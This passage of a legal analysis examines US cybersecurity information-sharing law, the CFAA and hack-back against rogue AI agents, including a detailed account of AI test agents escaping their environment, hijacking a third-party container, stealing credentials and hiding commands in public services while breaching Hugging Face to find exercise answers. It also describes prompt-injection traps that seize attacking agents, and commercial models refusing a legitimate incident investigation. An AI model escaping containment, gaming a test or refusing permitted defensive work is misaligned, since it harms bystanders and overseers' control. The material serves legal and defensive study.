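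Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that they should include threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The existing definitions may not cover these attacks, because the copying may break only the developer's terms of service, and the act excludes actions that merely violate a consumer agreement. The present definition works fairly well for an agent that breaks into computers.

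### How much do companies use the federal system?

To join Automated Indicator Sharing, a company signs an agreement and connects a dedicated server to its security equipment. The Congressional Research Service explains that new indicators then pass between machines in real time. In principle, a company could block an agent's server within moments of another company's report.

In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that participants had shared 93 percent fewer indicators through the system in 2022 than in 2020, largely because one major federal contributor had stopped sending data. That figure doesn't cover all sharing under the act, because companies can also exchange indicators directly or through industry groups. The number of indicators is also a crude measure, since one address that an attacker is using now is more useful than many stale ones.

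GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) was more positive about the act's overall effect, finding that work under it had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal agencies and others. The report noted that the agency in charge had tried to improve the quality and timeliness of the system's data, and had made agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help federal agencies that struggled to connect.

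As of November 2026, several experts GAO consulted still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in using AI for defense, and GAO included better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also saw uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. This is a reason to renew the act for longer, but renewal alone would not settle which kinds of AI information it covers.

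### Two lapses and a third deadline

The act first expired on September 30, 2025, and a government shutdown followed. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that Congress revived the act on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again during a second, partial shutdown. On February 3, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, and a later stopgap set the current deadline of December 11.

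Companies keep the act's protection for what they did before a lapse. Section 1510 of the U.S. Code keeps the act in effect for authorized actions taken before it expired and for information obtained through them. A company that shared an address in August 2025 was still protected for that sharing in October.

The act may not protect companies for information they shared during a lapse. Section 1510 describes one continuous period that begins on December 18, 2015, and the February renewal changed only its end date. A company sued over a warning it sent in October 2025 could therefore argue that the period now includes that month. Relying on this argument would be risky. Bureaucracy Times reported that official guidance treats the protections as absent during both lapses, and one of the renewal bills would have restored them retroactively, which suggests that its sponsors doubted a plain extension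 would.

A long renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would prohibit federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and told Roll Call that it would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He is angry largely at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which tried to influence content moderation during the Biden administration. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the act. The criticism seems fair, since nothing in the act authorizes anyone to remove speech. Even so, the bill is popular and requires Paul's cooperation, which gives him leverage to pass an amendment that might not pass on its own.

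Industry has tried to get around Paul through the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked the bill's negotiators to include a ten-year renewal, through 2035. They argued that defenders need to share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have also asked for a straightforward extension.

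The House version of the defense bill, which passed on July 22, contains the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. The Senate's bill also failed a procedural vote on July 14. In late November, less than three weeks before the deadline, the House and Senate had still not settled the matter.

None of the reported proposals would change what companies may do on other people's computers. Peters has sponsored one bill that would extend the act through fiscal 2035 without changes, and another that would also rename it and cover the first lapse retroactively. The provision in the House defense bill would extend the act for ten years. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has a bill that would renew the act through 2035 with some changes, and his committee approved it unanimously in 2025. Roll Call's account of these bills mentions no change to the rule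 on defensive measures and no plan to add them to section 1505.

White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that, at a hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fall short on AI attacks, including for rogue models, before lawmakers write more. The 2015 act is one of those existing laws, and it was then nine days from expiring.

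### What companies could do without the act

The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act's authorizations, the exchange of threat information and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". During the act's first lapse, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute predicted that other industries would share less and leave "blind spots", according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*.

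The lapses have not confirmed the stronger prediction. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. His members had already organized themselves to share, so they are probably less easily deterred than most companies. The lapses were also short, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect, but how much larger depends on what other laws allow.

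If the act expired, the freight company could still cut off the agent and shut it down, because a company's control over its own machines does not come from the act. The CFAA forbids access without authorization, and the company needs nobody's authorization to turn off its own server. Security contractors could also keep working on customers' systems, because the customers' consent makes the access lawful, so a collapse of the market seems unlikely. The company would lose the "notwithstanding" phrase as a defense, but not immunity from suits over defensive measures, which it never had.

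If the act expired, monitoring would become legally riskier because the old doubts about the Wiretap Act would return. The Wiretap Act's exception for protecting a provider's own property would cover much of what a company does to find an intruder in its own network, and employees can consent to monitoring through a clear workplace policy. Scanning email from outsiders would be harder to defend because they usually have not consented.

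Intercepting an AI agent's own commands carries less legal risk than scanning everyone's mail. The commands arrive at a program on the company's server, so the company can argue that it is a party to the communication and may itself consent to the interception. An AI agent cannot sue, and a person who was directing it could try, but would first have to admit a connection to the break-in.

Much of the sharing could continue too. The freight company's notes on what an agent did to its server are its own business records, and it may generally give them to anyone. The Wiretap Act bans intercepting messages in transit, so it largely doesn't apply to a prompt log the company finds on its own disk. The Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure don't apply either, because the company does not offer email or storage to the public. The company would still have to watch for personal information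 and confidentiality agreements. DWT advised companies to review their sharing agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing if the act is not in force.

Expiry would hinder live sharing of message contents more, because the Justice Department's lawyers did not think the provider exception covered protecting a competitor. Competitors would also lose their antitrust exemption and have only the government's 2014 statement to rely on. Companies that report to the government would depend on the general exemptions in public-records law and might have to argue over whether they had waived privilege.

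The federal government could not make up for the lost sharing by compelling companies to report. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, but the rule implementing it missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. Even once in force, the rule will require reports only after an incident, whereas the 2015 act lets companies exchange warnings continuously with one another and with the government.

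Cloud and email providers would lose the most if the act expired, and a rogue AI would often be using their machines. The Stored Communications Act generally lets these providers give other companies customer records that don't reveal the contents of messages, but it restricts giving the same records to the government. There are exceptions for customer consent, protecting the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A provider that found an AI agent on a customer's rented server might well qualify for one of these exceptions, but while the agent kept running, the provider's lawyers would have to decide which one applied before it sent the records to the FBI.

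## What stops a company from acting on a machine it does not own?

The 2015 act neither authorizes a company to act on other people's computers nor punishes it for doing so. The prohibition comes mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The relevant offenses do not depend on motive, so a victim who breaks into a computer to stop an attack can commit them just as the attacker can.

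### Access, damage and lawsuits

Suppose the hospital traces the attack to the accounting firm's server. The hospital's security staff find a way into the server, look through the AI agent's files and shut the agent down. They have probably committed two federal offenses.

The first is unauthorized access, which means intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, so it covers practically every machine on the internet, including many abroad. The hospital's staff could commit this offense just by reading the agent's files, even if they broke nothing. A first offense, including an attempt, carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the intruder sought commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

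The second is damage, which the CFAA defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. A company can commit one version of this offense without logging in, by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorization. The earlier example of a router that floods an attacker's machine with traffic falls under this version. Two other versions punish damage that results from unauthorized access, one when the intruder was reckless and the other even when the intruder was careful. If the hospital's staff logged in, stopped the agent and accidentally corrupted the firm's tax records, having been cautious would not be a defense.

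Intentionally damaging a computer carries up to ten years in prison if the damage causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year, disrupts someone's medical care, injures someone, threatens public safety or affects ten or more computers. A company seldom knows what else a hijacked machine is doing, so it cannot tell in advance how serious its offense will be.

The accounting firm could also sue for compensation and an injunction. It would have to show one of several kinds of harm, and the easiest to show is a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage, so the firm could reach $5,000 by hiring investigators to find out who had logged in, even if the hospital had broken nothing. But the firm would have to separate that cost from the cost of the AI agent's own break-in.

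### Whose permission counts

The CFAA does not define "authorization". Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer crimes prosecutor, compares the statute to the law of trespass, under which the owner or operator of a property decides who may enter. *The Hackback Debate* (Baker, Kerr and Volokh, 2012) collects the exchange of blog posts in which he made the comparison.

On that reading, an intruder has no authorization and so cannot give it to anyone else. If an AI agent has taken over the accounting firm's server, only the firm can authorize the hospital to access it, even if the agent controls every password on the machine and would share one on request. The hospital would also need the attacker's authorization to access a server the attacker owns, because the CFAA has no exception for computers that belong to criminals.

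A company that wants to work on someone's rented virtual server would be wise to ask both the customer and the cloud provider for permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a platform operator may revoke an outsider's access even when the platform's users have agreed to it. By analogy, a customer's permission might not protect a company that the cloud provider has told to stay out.

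The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021 by ruling that using an authorized account for an improper purpose is not in itself a crime. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, doubt that this helps anyone who enters an attacker's system without permission. They seem right, since the ruling concerns people who were already allowed to use the computer.

State law adds to the risk. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly exploited a software flaw to enter another organization's systems would violate both the CFAA and "analogous state computer crime statutes." The 2015 act would not override those state statutes in such a case.

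If the server is in another country, both the CFAA and that country's law can apply. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires its members to criminalize access "without right". Permission from the US government would not necessarily count as a right in another country's courts, and a company under attack may not know which country the server is in.

### Could a company plead self-defense?

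The CFAA has no self-defense clause. Lawyers who think a victim may legally hack back anyway make two main arguments, one about what "authorization" means and one about defenses that courts recognize even when a statute doesn't mention them.

Stewart Baker, a former official of the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, made the first argument. The CFAA defines a related phrase, "exceeds authorized access", by what a person is "entitled" to obtain. Baker argued that victims are entitled to pursue their stolen data onto the machine where the thief put it. If that machine belongs to an innocent third party, he reasoned, the owner has already lost control of it. A victim who looks for evidence there does little further harm and may find hundreds of other victims. Where a criminal law is ambiguous, courts read it in the defendant's favor.

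Kerr answered that the statute protects computers, not the data on them. You can't break into a neighbor's house to take back a baseball glove the neighbor borrowed. Kerr also thought the theory had no obvious limit, since a copyright holder could use it to search the computer of anyone suspected of piracy. Baker replied that courts could insist on strong evidence and reject trivial claims. Doing so would require courts to create a good deal of law that Congress had not written.

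Kerr's argument is stronger, and the hospital would gain little even if Baker were right. Baker was defending the gathering of information, but stopping an AI agent means changing something on the machine where it runs. Baker conceded that "all bets are off" once a victim damages a third party's machine.

Eugene Volokh, another law professor, made the second argument in a separate exchange with Kerr, also in *The Hackback Debate*. Federal courts accept self-defense in assault cases, although federal assault law does not mention it. They even excuse felons, who are normally barred from having guns, for picking one up to meet an imminent deadly threat. Volokh saw defense of property as another defense that courts could recognize without a statute mentioning it, and thought it might cover a victim who disables an attacking computer.

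Kerr doubted that defense of property could excuse a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a case about duress, the Supreme Court considered what Congress would have wanted for the particular crime. In the CFAA, Congress exempted lawful police and intelligence work but not self-help. Kerr also found only about 30 federal cases that discussed defense of property, nearly all of them about physical assaults. Volokh read *Dixon* to mean that Congress legislates against a background of traditional defenses, which still apply when a statute doesn't mention them. Kerr acknowledged that there were no cases on the question and that both of them were guessing.

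Defense of property applies poorly to a hijacked server, even on Volokh's account. In the treatise Volokh relied on, the defense covers conduct that harms "the aggressor", and the accounting firm whose server was hijacked is not the aggressor. Volokh raised this difficulty himself, asking whether the owner's carelessness should matter and what should happen if the machine belonged to a hospital or a 911 center, where disabling it might kill someone.

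Necessity is a closer match, because it can excuse harm to an innocent person that prevents something worse. Kerr suggested that it fit Baker's concerns better than any other existing doctrine, but conceded that it was too vague for companies to rely on. Baker pointed out that the defense might not exist in federal law. If it does, the hospital would probably have to show that it had no lawful way to avoid the harm, such as blocking the traffic or telephoning the firm.

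The 2015 act, passed after the debate, has strengthened Kerr's position. Congress has considered what a victim may do, and the negotiators wrote that this did not include hacking back. One of Volokh's fallback arguments used a provision of the Model Penal Code, an influential draft of criminal law, that withholds a justification if a legislative purpose to exclude it "plainly appears". Volokh's side could answer that the act does not limit "otherwise lawful activity", so any defense that existed in 2012 still exists. That is a fair reading, but it only preserves a defense that no court in the debate had recognized.

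Kerr's practical objection, that a counterattack may hit the wrong computer, is especially strong when the attacker is a rogue AI. An attack can pass through several computers, and the victim sees only the last one. Someone who wants a computer attacked can therefore route an attack through it and wait for the victim to retaliate. An AI agent with several hijacked servers could cause the same mistake without planning to, by moving to another server before the counterattack arrived.

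The Justice Department has long told companies not to hack back. Its manual on computer crime, which Baker quoted, warns that hacking back "may be illegal, regardless of the motive", and that most attacks come from the compromised systems of unwitting third parties. Baker took "may" as a sign that the department was unsure of the law. The department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2015) also treated many forms of hacking back as impermissible, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents*. Leslie Caldwell, who then led the department's Criminal Division, spoke against hacking back even to retrieve or delete stolen data, as JD Supra's *Should We Hack Back?* reported.

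*On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes John Carlin, a former official, who calls accessing or damaging a hacker's system "likely prohibited" without government oversight or authorization. A company that relied on that "likely" would be asking its employees to risk prison on an untested theory.

### Traps that start at home

A company can also affect an outside machine without breaking into it, by leaving something on its own network for an intruder to find. The measures below are listed roughly in order of increasing legal risk, though a bad design can make any of them illegal.

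A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake service that no honest user has reason to touch. It harms nobody else's computer, so the 2015 act's exclusion does not apply to it. The company accesses only its own machine, so it does not violate the CFAA either. Steptoe's *Taking the Offense to Defend Networks* calls decoys on a company's own network apparently legal and unlikely to hurt bystanders.

They can also work well against AI. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had AI models study web applications in advance and plan fake pages and passwords for them. Software moved any visitor who used these to an isolated copy of the application, where a successful attack did no real harm. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real targets without this defense and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its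 release in July 2026, compromised 20 of 40 without the defense and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new targets, ARTEX compromised 15 without the defense and none with it.

The experiment made the defender's job easier in one respect, because the software could attribute every request to a single attacker. A real agent that changed its address would be treated as a new visitor. The isolation also seems to matter a great deal. In *AgentTrap* (Roh et al., 2026), a decoy that adapted to the attacker's behavior but left the real weak point reachable reduced attack success only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

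A decoy can also help identify an attacker. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that require text, such as a record of a proposed change, before they release worthless credentials. Because AI models write differently, the researchers could use this text to pick the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. The text still provided useful evidence when they told agents to give a false name. A company that knows which model is attacking it can contact the model's developer, although this won't help much if the model file is public.

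**Files that report their location.** A company can plant a document that contacts the company when someone opens it. In the mildest version, the document links to an image on the company's server, and the reader's software reveals its internet address by fetching the image. Visiting a website does roughly the same thing, so this is hard to describe as access to the reader's computer. A bait document with a hidden program, which Congress ruled out in 2015, is different because it would let the company obtain information from the reader's machine, which the CFAA forbids.

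Lawyers disagree somewhat about the cases in between. Steptoe thinks a company could probably deploy a beacon lawfully, depending on how it works. But Raghavan and colleagues warn that a file that keeps reporting after a thief has taken it outside the network could violate the CFAA, and that software that records keystrokes or takes screenshots could also violate wiretap laws.

If an AI agent copies the file to the accounting firm's server, the beacon may reveal only the firm's address, not the location of the model. The hospital can still use that address to warn the firm. But an agent that reads the file as plain text may never load the image, and then the beacon sends nothing.

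**Traffic redirection.** A company can change the address directory on its own network so that programs trying to reach a known command and control server reach one of the company's servers instead. The intruder loses contact with those programs, and the company can study their messages. Raghavan and colleagues list this technique, called a sinkhole, among the low-risk defenses. A sinkhole passes both tests for the same reason a decoy does.

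The company's legal risk grows if it redirects other people's traffic. Suppose it registers an internet domain that an attacker has let lapse. Infected machines all over the world may then contact the company for instructions. If the company replies with a command to delete the AI agent, it deliberately impairs a program on computers whose owners have not consented. Even if the deletion is helpful, doing this to ten or more machines could mean a sentence of up to ten years.

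**Text that misleads an AI agent.** An AI agent can sometimes treat text in a server's reply as an instruction and change its behavior, a weakness called prompt injection. Attackers usually exploit it against companies' AI assistants, but a defender can use it against an attacking agent.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tested this with a system called Mantis. Once an agent had broken into a decoy, Mantis added text to the decoy's replies. One version tried to trap the agent in a search of fake folders to waste time and money. The researchers tested Mantis against three attack programs running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten runs for each combination of attacker, model and target. The targets were deliberately easy practice machines, and the programs usually broke into them when they were undefended. With the trap in place,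 the agent stayed stuck until the time limit in at least nine of every ten runs.

Those models are now old, and *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train and build newer ones to resist injected instructions. The weakness may never disappear entirely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that someone can always construct a setting in which a forbidden action looks legitimate to an agent, unless the agent's defenses also block legitimate actions. But a company can't count on planted text working against the next agent that attacks it. *Optional Traps* (2026) therefore avoids planted text and uses only ordinary fake assets and a fake credential.

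The law on misleading text is unsettled. Text that gives the agent false information about the company's own server resembles any other decoy. Text that gets the agent to delete files on the accounting firm's server destroys another owner's information, so the 2015 act does not cover it. Text that stalls the agent is an intermediate case. The researchers wanted to make attacks expensive for the attacker, but a rogue AI may be running on a hijacked server or a stolen account, in which case an innocent party would pay. A few dollars of wasted computing is probably not substantial harm, but thousands of dollars might be.

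The CFAA's damage offense could also apply, because it covers the transmission of "information" as well as code. Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, questions in *Ignore Prior Instructions* whether ordinary language planted for an AI agent is covered, and whether the person who planted it caused what the agent then decided to do. The first doubt seems weak, since text is plainly information. The second is more serious because there is no settled rule on how much the agent's own choice matters, though a defender who wrote the text to produce the damage would have trouble blaming the agent.

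The other version of Mantis used text to try to make the agent give the defender control of the machine it was working from. It succeeded in at least 80 percent of runs for each combination. Across both versions, the defender succeeded in about 95 percent of runs and the attackers in less than 3 percent. The researchers ran the experiments in isolated environments, partly because of the legal problems with hacking back.

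This measure carries the most legal risk of the five. The text sits on the company's own server, which respects the own-network limit, but the measure "provides unauthorized access" to someone else's system, which is almost exactly the wording of the 2015 act's exclusion. Under the CFAA, the company might borrow Khanna's argument about attackers that the person who plants the text never enters the other computer, because the agent does everything. That argument fails once the company uses the connection, because staff who type a command on the accounting firm's server are accessing it themselves, and the agent had no authority to let them in. *Say Shibboleth*, which shares two authors with the Mantis study, says that methods of this kind are not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back.

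### Why the developer may be safer than the defender

A company that deliberately stops a rogue AI may face harsher treatment under the CFAA than the company that built the AI. The issue became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

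Leonard Bailey once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section. "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today," he told Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, an article for the news site CyberScoop. Under the department's own policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at the AI companies had told the agents to break in. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues more generally that hacking law assumes a human intended the intrusion.

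A defender cannot claim that the access was unintentional. The hospital's staff know that the server belongs to someone else and that nobody has given them permission to use it, and they log in on purpose. Any memo they write beforehand to explain why they need to do it is evidence of intent.

Others think developers are more exposed than Bailey suggests. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that accounts of the Hugging Face incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known its agents might cause one, and that after several incidents, the next is "at a minimum knowing".

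Ohm's comparison assumes the point in dispute, because an employee can form an intention and the law has not decided whether an agent can. Kajunju's argument is stronger on fairness than as a reading of the statute. Knowing that an agent *might* break into a computer looks more like recklessness than intent, and the CFAA's reckless-damage offense still requires intentional access. The case against a developer would be much stronger if the developer's staff saw an intrusion under way and let the agent continue.

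Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses a case about AI agents that act on users' behalf, suggests that legal exposure may also depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's server. Victims who sue face a further obstacle. The CFAA allows no suit for negligent software design, so they would have to rely on other law, such as state negligence rules. Regulators might also act, and some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the Federal Trade Commission could treat such intrusions as an unfair trade practice. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in December, House Democrats were signaling new rules for AI companies while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

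Bailey's reasoning could also protect a defender whose own AI agent hacks back without being told to, as the freight company's might. Like a developer, the company could argue that no human intended the access. Raghavan and colleagues warn companies not to expect much from this argument, since an agent's autonomy does not shield the organization that deployed it. The argument would be even weaker for a company that gave its agent broad powers and vague orders in the hope that it would hack back, because a prosecutor could use that hope to prove intent.

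## What could the victim do when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. In July 2026, while the 2015 act was in force, AI agents broke into the systems behind the website. The company had to respond without knowing who had built the agents or where they were running. It did nearly all its known defensive work on its own systems, so the incident is a fair test of how much a company can achieve within the own-network limit.

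### A weekend inside Hugging Face's systems

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems when agents in the test left their closed environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on two models. GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer safeguards than the version customers use, and a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of the work. More than 700 agents took part, according to an analysis by the research nonprofit METR that Muncaster (2026) described in the Infosecurity Magazine article *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*.

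The agents first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and first ran their own commands on such a machine at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines that the company manages together). They also collected passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. Their last known action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

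Blocking the agents by address would have been difficult. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (temporary, isolated environments for running code). The agents also passed instructions and results through ordinary public services rather than a command and control server of their own. These services included text-sharing sites, a site that records web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. Security filters tend to allow traffic to such sites because so many people use them legitimately.

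Customers lost less than the agents' access might suggest. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the exercises.

### Finding the agents and removing them

AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but late. The company uses a language model to sort through its security records and separate real warnings from daily noise, and a combination of warnings exposed the intrusion. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nothing had connected them or raised their priority. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's engineers partly explained the delay by saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked.

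The weekend probably made matters worse. Afterward, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The change suggests that its weekend cover had been thin, though the company did not say so.

Once it knew about the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws through which the agents had entered, removed their programs and rebuilt the compromised machines. It canceled and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The security training organization SANS reports in *SEC536* that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not distinguish the exercises' harmless code from real malicious programs.

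Hugging Face's response falls well within the act's permission for defensive measures. The company repaired its own software and canceled keys to its own services. Some of its production machines ran in public clouds, where, like any cloud customer, it would have relied on its rental contracts for the providers' consent. The agents had also taken dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face could ask those companies to replace the keys, or replace them itself through its account settings, but it had no authority to enter the companies' systems to check whether anyone had used the keys.

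Part of the agents' command and control ran on Hugging Face's own website. The agents had left commands in a public Hugging Face dataset, and their programs inside the company collected the commands every five seconds. Hugging Face could close this channel itself because it hosted the dataset, whereas most victims would have to ask another company to do it.

Hugging Face could even have acted before the attack. On July 10 the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user access tokens, which serve as passwords, in a public dataset on the company's own site. Under the act, the company could have searched its public datasets for such tokens and canceled any it found.

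Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. The FBI declined to comment, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, so it's hard to judge whether the report produced any results before OpenAI came forward.

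### The AI models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to know which keys the agents had stolen before it could cancel them all. It had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions, too many for people to read quickly, and much of the material was encrypted. A simple search of the log found only a quarter of the secrets that the company eventually recovered.

Hugging Face therefore wanted AI models to read the log. It first sent the agents' commands and attack programs to leading commercial models that run in their developers' data centers. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

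Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the model file for others to run. The company ran it on its own hardware, where no outside provider could refuse a request. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days and let it "match the adversary's speed". That speed applies only to reading the log, since the intruders had already spent two and a half days inside.

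The refusal had nothing to do with the law. The act allows a company to monitor its own systems with any software it likes, but does not require an AI provider to serve that company. Hugging Face also avoided a legal question by using its own hardware. Sending the whole log to an AI provider would have given another company the stolen credentials and perhaps customers' information, and the act's protection for sharing might not have covered that.

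*'Agents find a way' as AI attacks evolve* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called this problem a "guardrail asymmetry". The group advised companies to test an open-weight model before they need one. It also warned that AI can invent evidence during an investigation, so analysts should check what it reconstructs against clean copies of their systems. A small company may struggle to test a model in advance, since large models need expensive hardware. Hugging Face had the hardware and some of the world's best-qualified staff for this job.

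OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the incident that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. This access may help in a future attack, but in July it came a week after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

### Machines and accounts that belonged to others

Starting July 9, the agents attacked Hugging Face through an application on Modal, a cloud company that rents computing power for AI work, rather than directly from OpenAI's test environment. Someone had put the application online to run code that visitors submitted, and had not protected it with a password. The agents took full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the application ran, and used it to store tools and relay traffic.

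The container was third-party infrastructure. Modal owned the machine, a Modal customer had deployed the application, and neither had any quarrel with Hugging Face. Modal said in a short public statement that its platform and the barriers between its customers had held, that no other customer's work was affected, and that customers should require a login for anything they expose to the internet. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Nolan much the same. Modal did not say in the statement when it learned of the problem or whether it or its customer had shut the application down.

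Hugging Face revised its account of the launch point twice. It first amended its timeline to make clear that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised, Fortune (2026) reported. On July 30 it corrected the timeline again to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. So more than two weeks after the attack, Hugging Face still could not name the person whose consent it would have needed to work on the container. Modal could presumably have identified its customer from its billing records.

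The agents also used other people's credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services in connection with the Hugging Face attack. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI calls the service that held the stored data "Organization 1" and found no sign that the agents had affected its systems beyond that account. OpenAI was still notifying service owners on July 28, 15 days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face.

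### Who could lawfully do what

Responding to the whole attack took powers that no single company had:

| Response | Who could lawfully do it | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the agents off from Hugging Face and rebuild its machines | Hugging Face | Cut off by July 13, about two and a half days after the first data theft |
| Cancel the stolen Hugging Face keys | Hugging Face | Under way by July 16 |
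| Stop the application used as a launch point | Modal or its customer | Modal's statement gives no date |
| Remove the agents' files from the Organization 1 account | The account's owner or Organization 1 | OpenAI began arranging it on about July 20 |
| Delete the agents' messages on public link services | The companies that run those services | Many were still public in late September |
| Stop the test that was driving the agents | OpenAI | July 19 to 20 |
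| Shut down the research model and its relatives | OpenAI | July 23 to 29 |

The own-network limit also applied to OpenAI. Its agents had put files in the Organization 1 account, but the account still did not belong to OpenAI. OpenAI could look at files that were public, and it describes a "controlled process" to preserve and remove them. To remove them lawfully, it would have needed the cooperation of either the account's owner or Organization 1.

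Hugging Face may have gone beyond its own systems in one respect. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company mentions a "counter-intervention" during which it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launch point on Modal. It used these logs to reconstruct the attack. The passage does not mention anyone's consent. If Modal or its customer supplied the logs, or agreed in writing to let Hugging Face collect them, obtaining them poses no difficulty under the act. If Hugging Face collected them without permission, the act did not authorize the collection, and the CFAA might have prohibited it.

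Even then, Hugging Face could argue, as most victims could not, that the application's owner had given everyone access, because the application ran code for anyone on the internet. That argument is weaker for somebody who reads files that an intruder left in the container after taking it over than for somebody who uses the application as its owner intended.

The agents had also used a stolen key to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face could therefore lawfully watch the container's traffic on that network and disconnect the container. But the connection did not make the container Hugging Face's property, so searching it still required consent.

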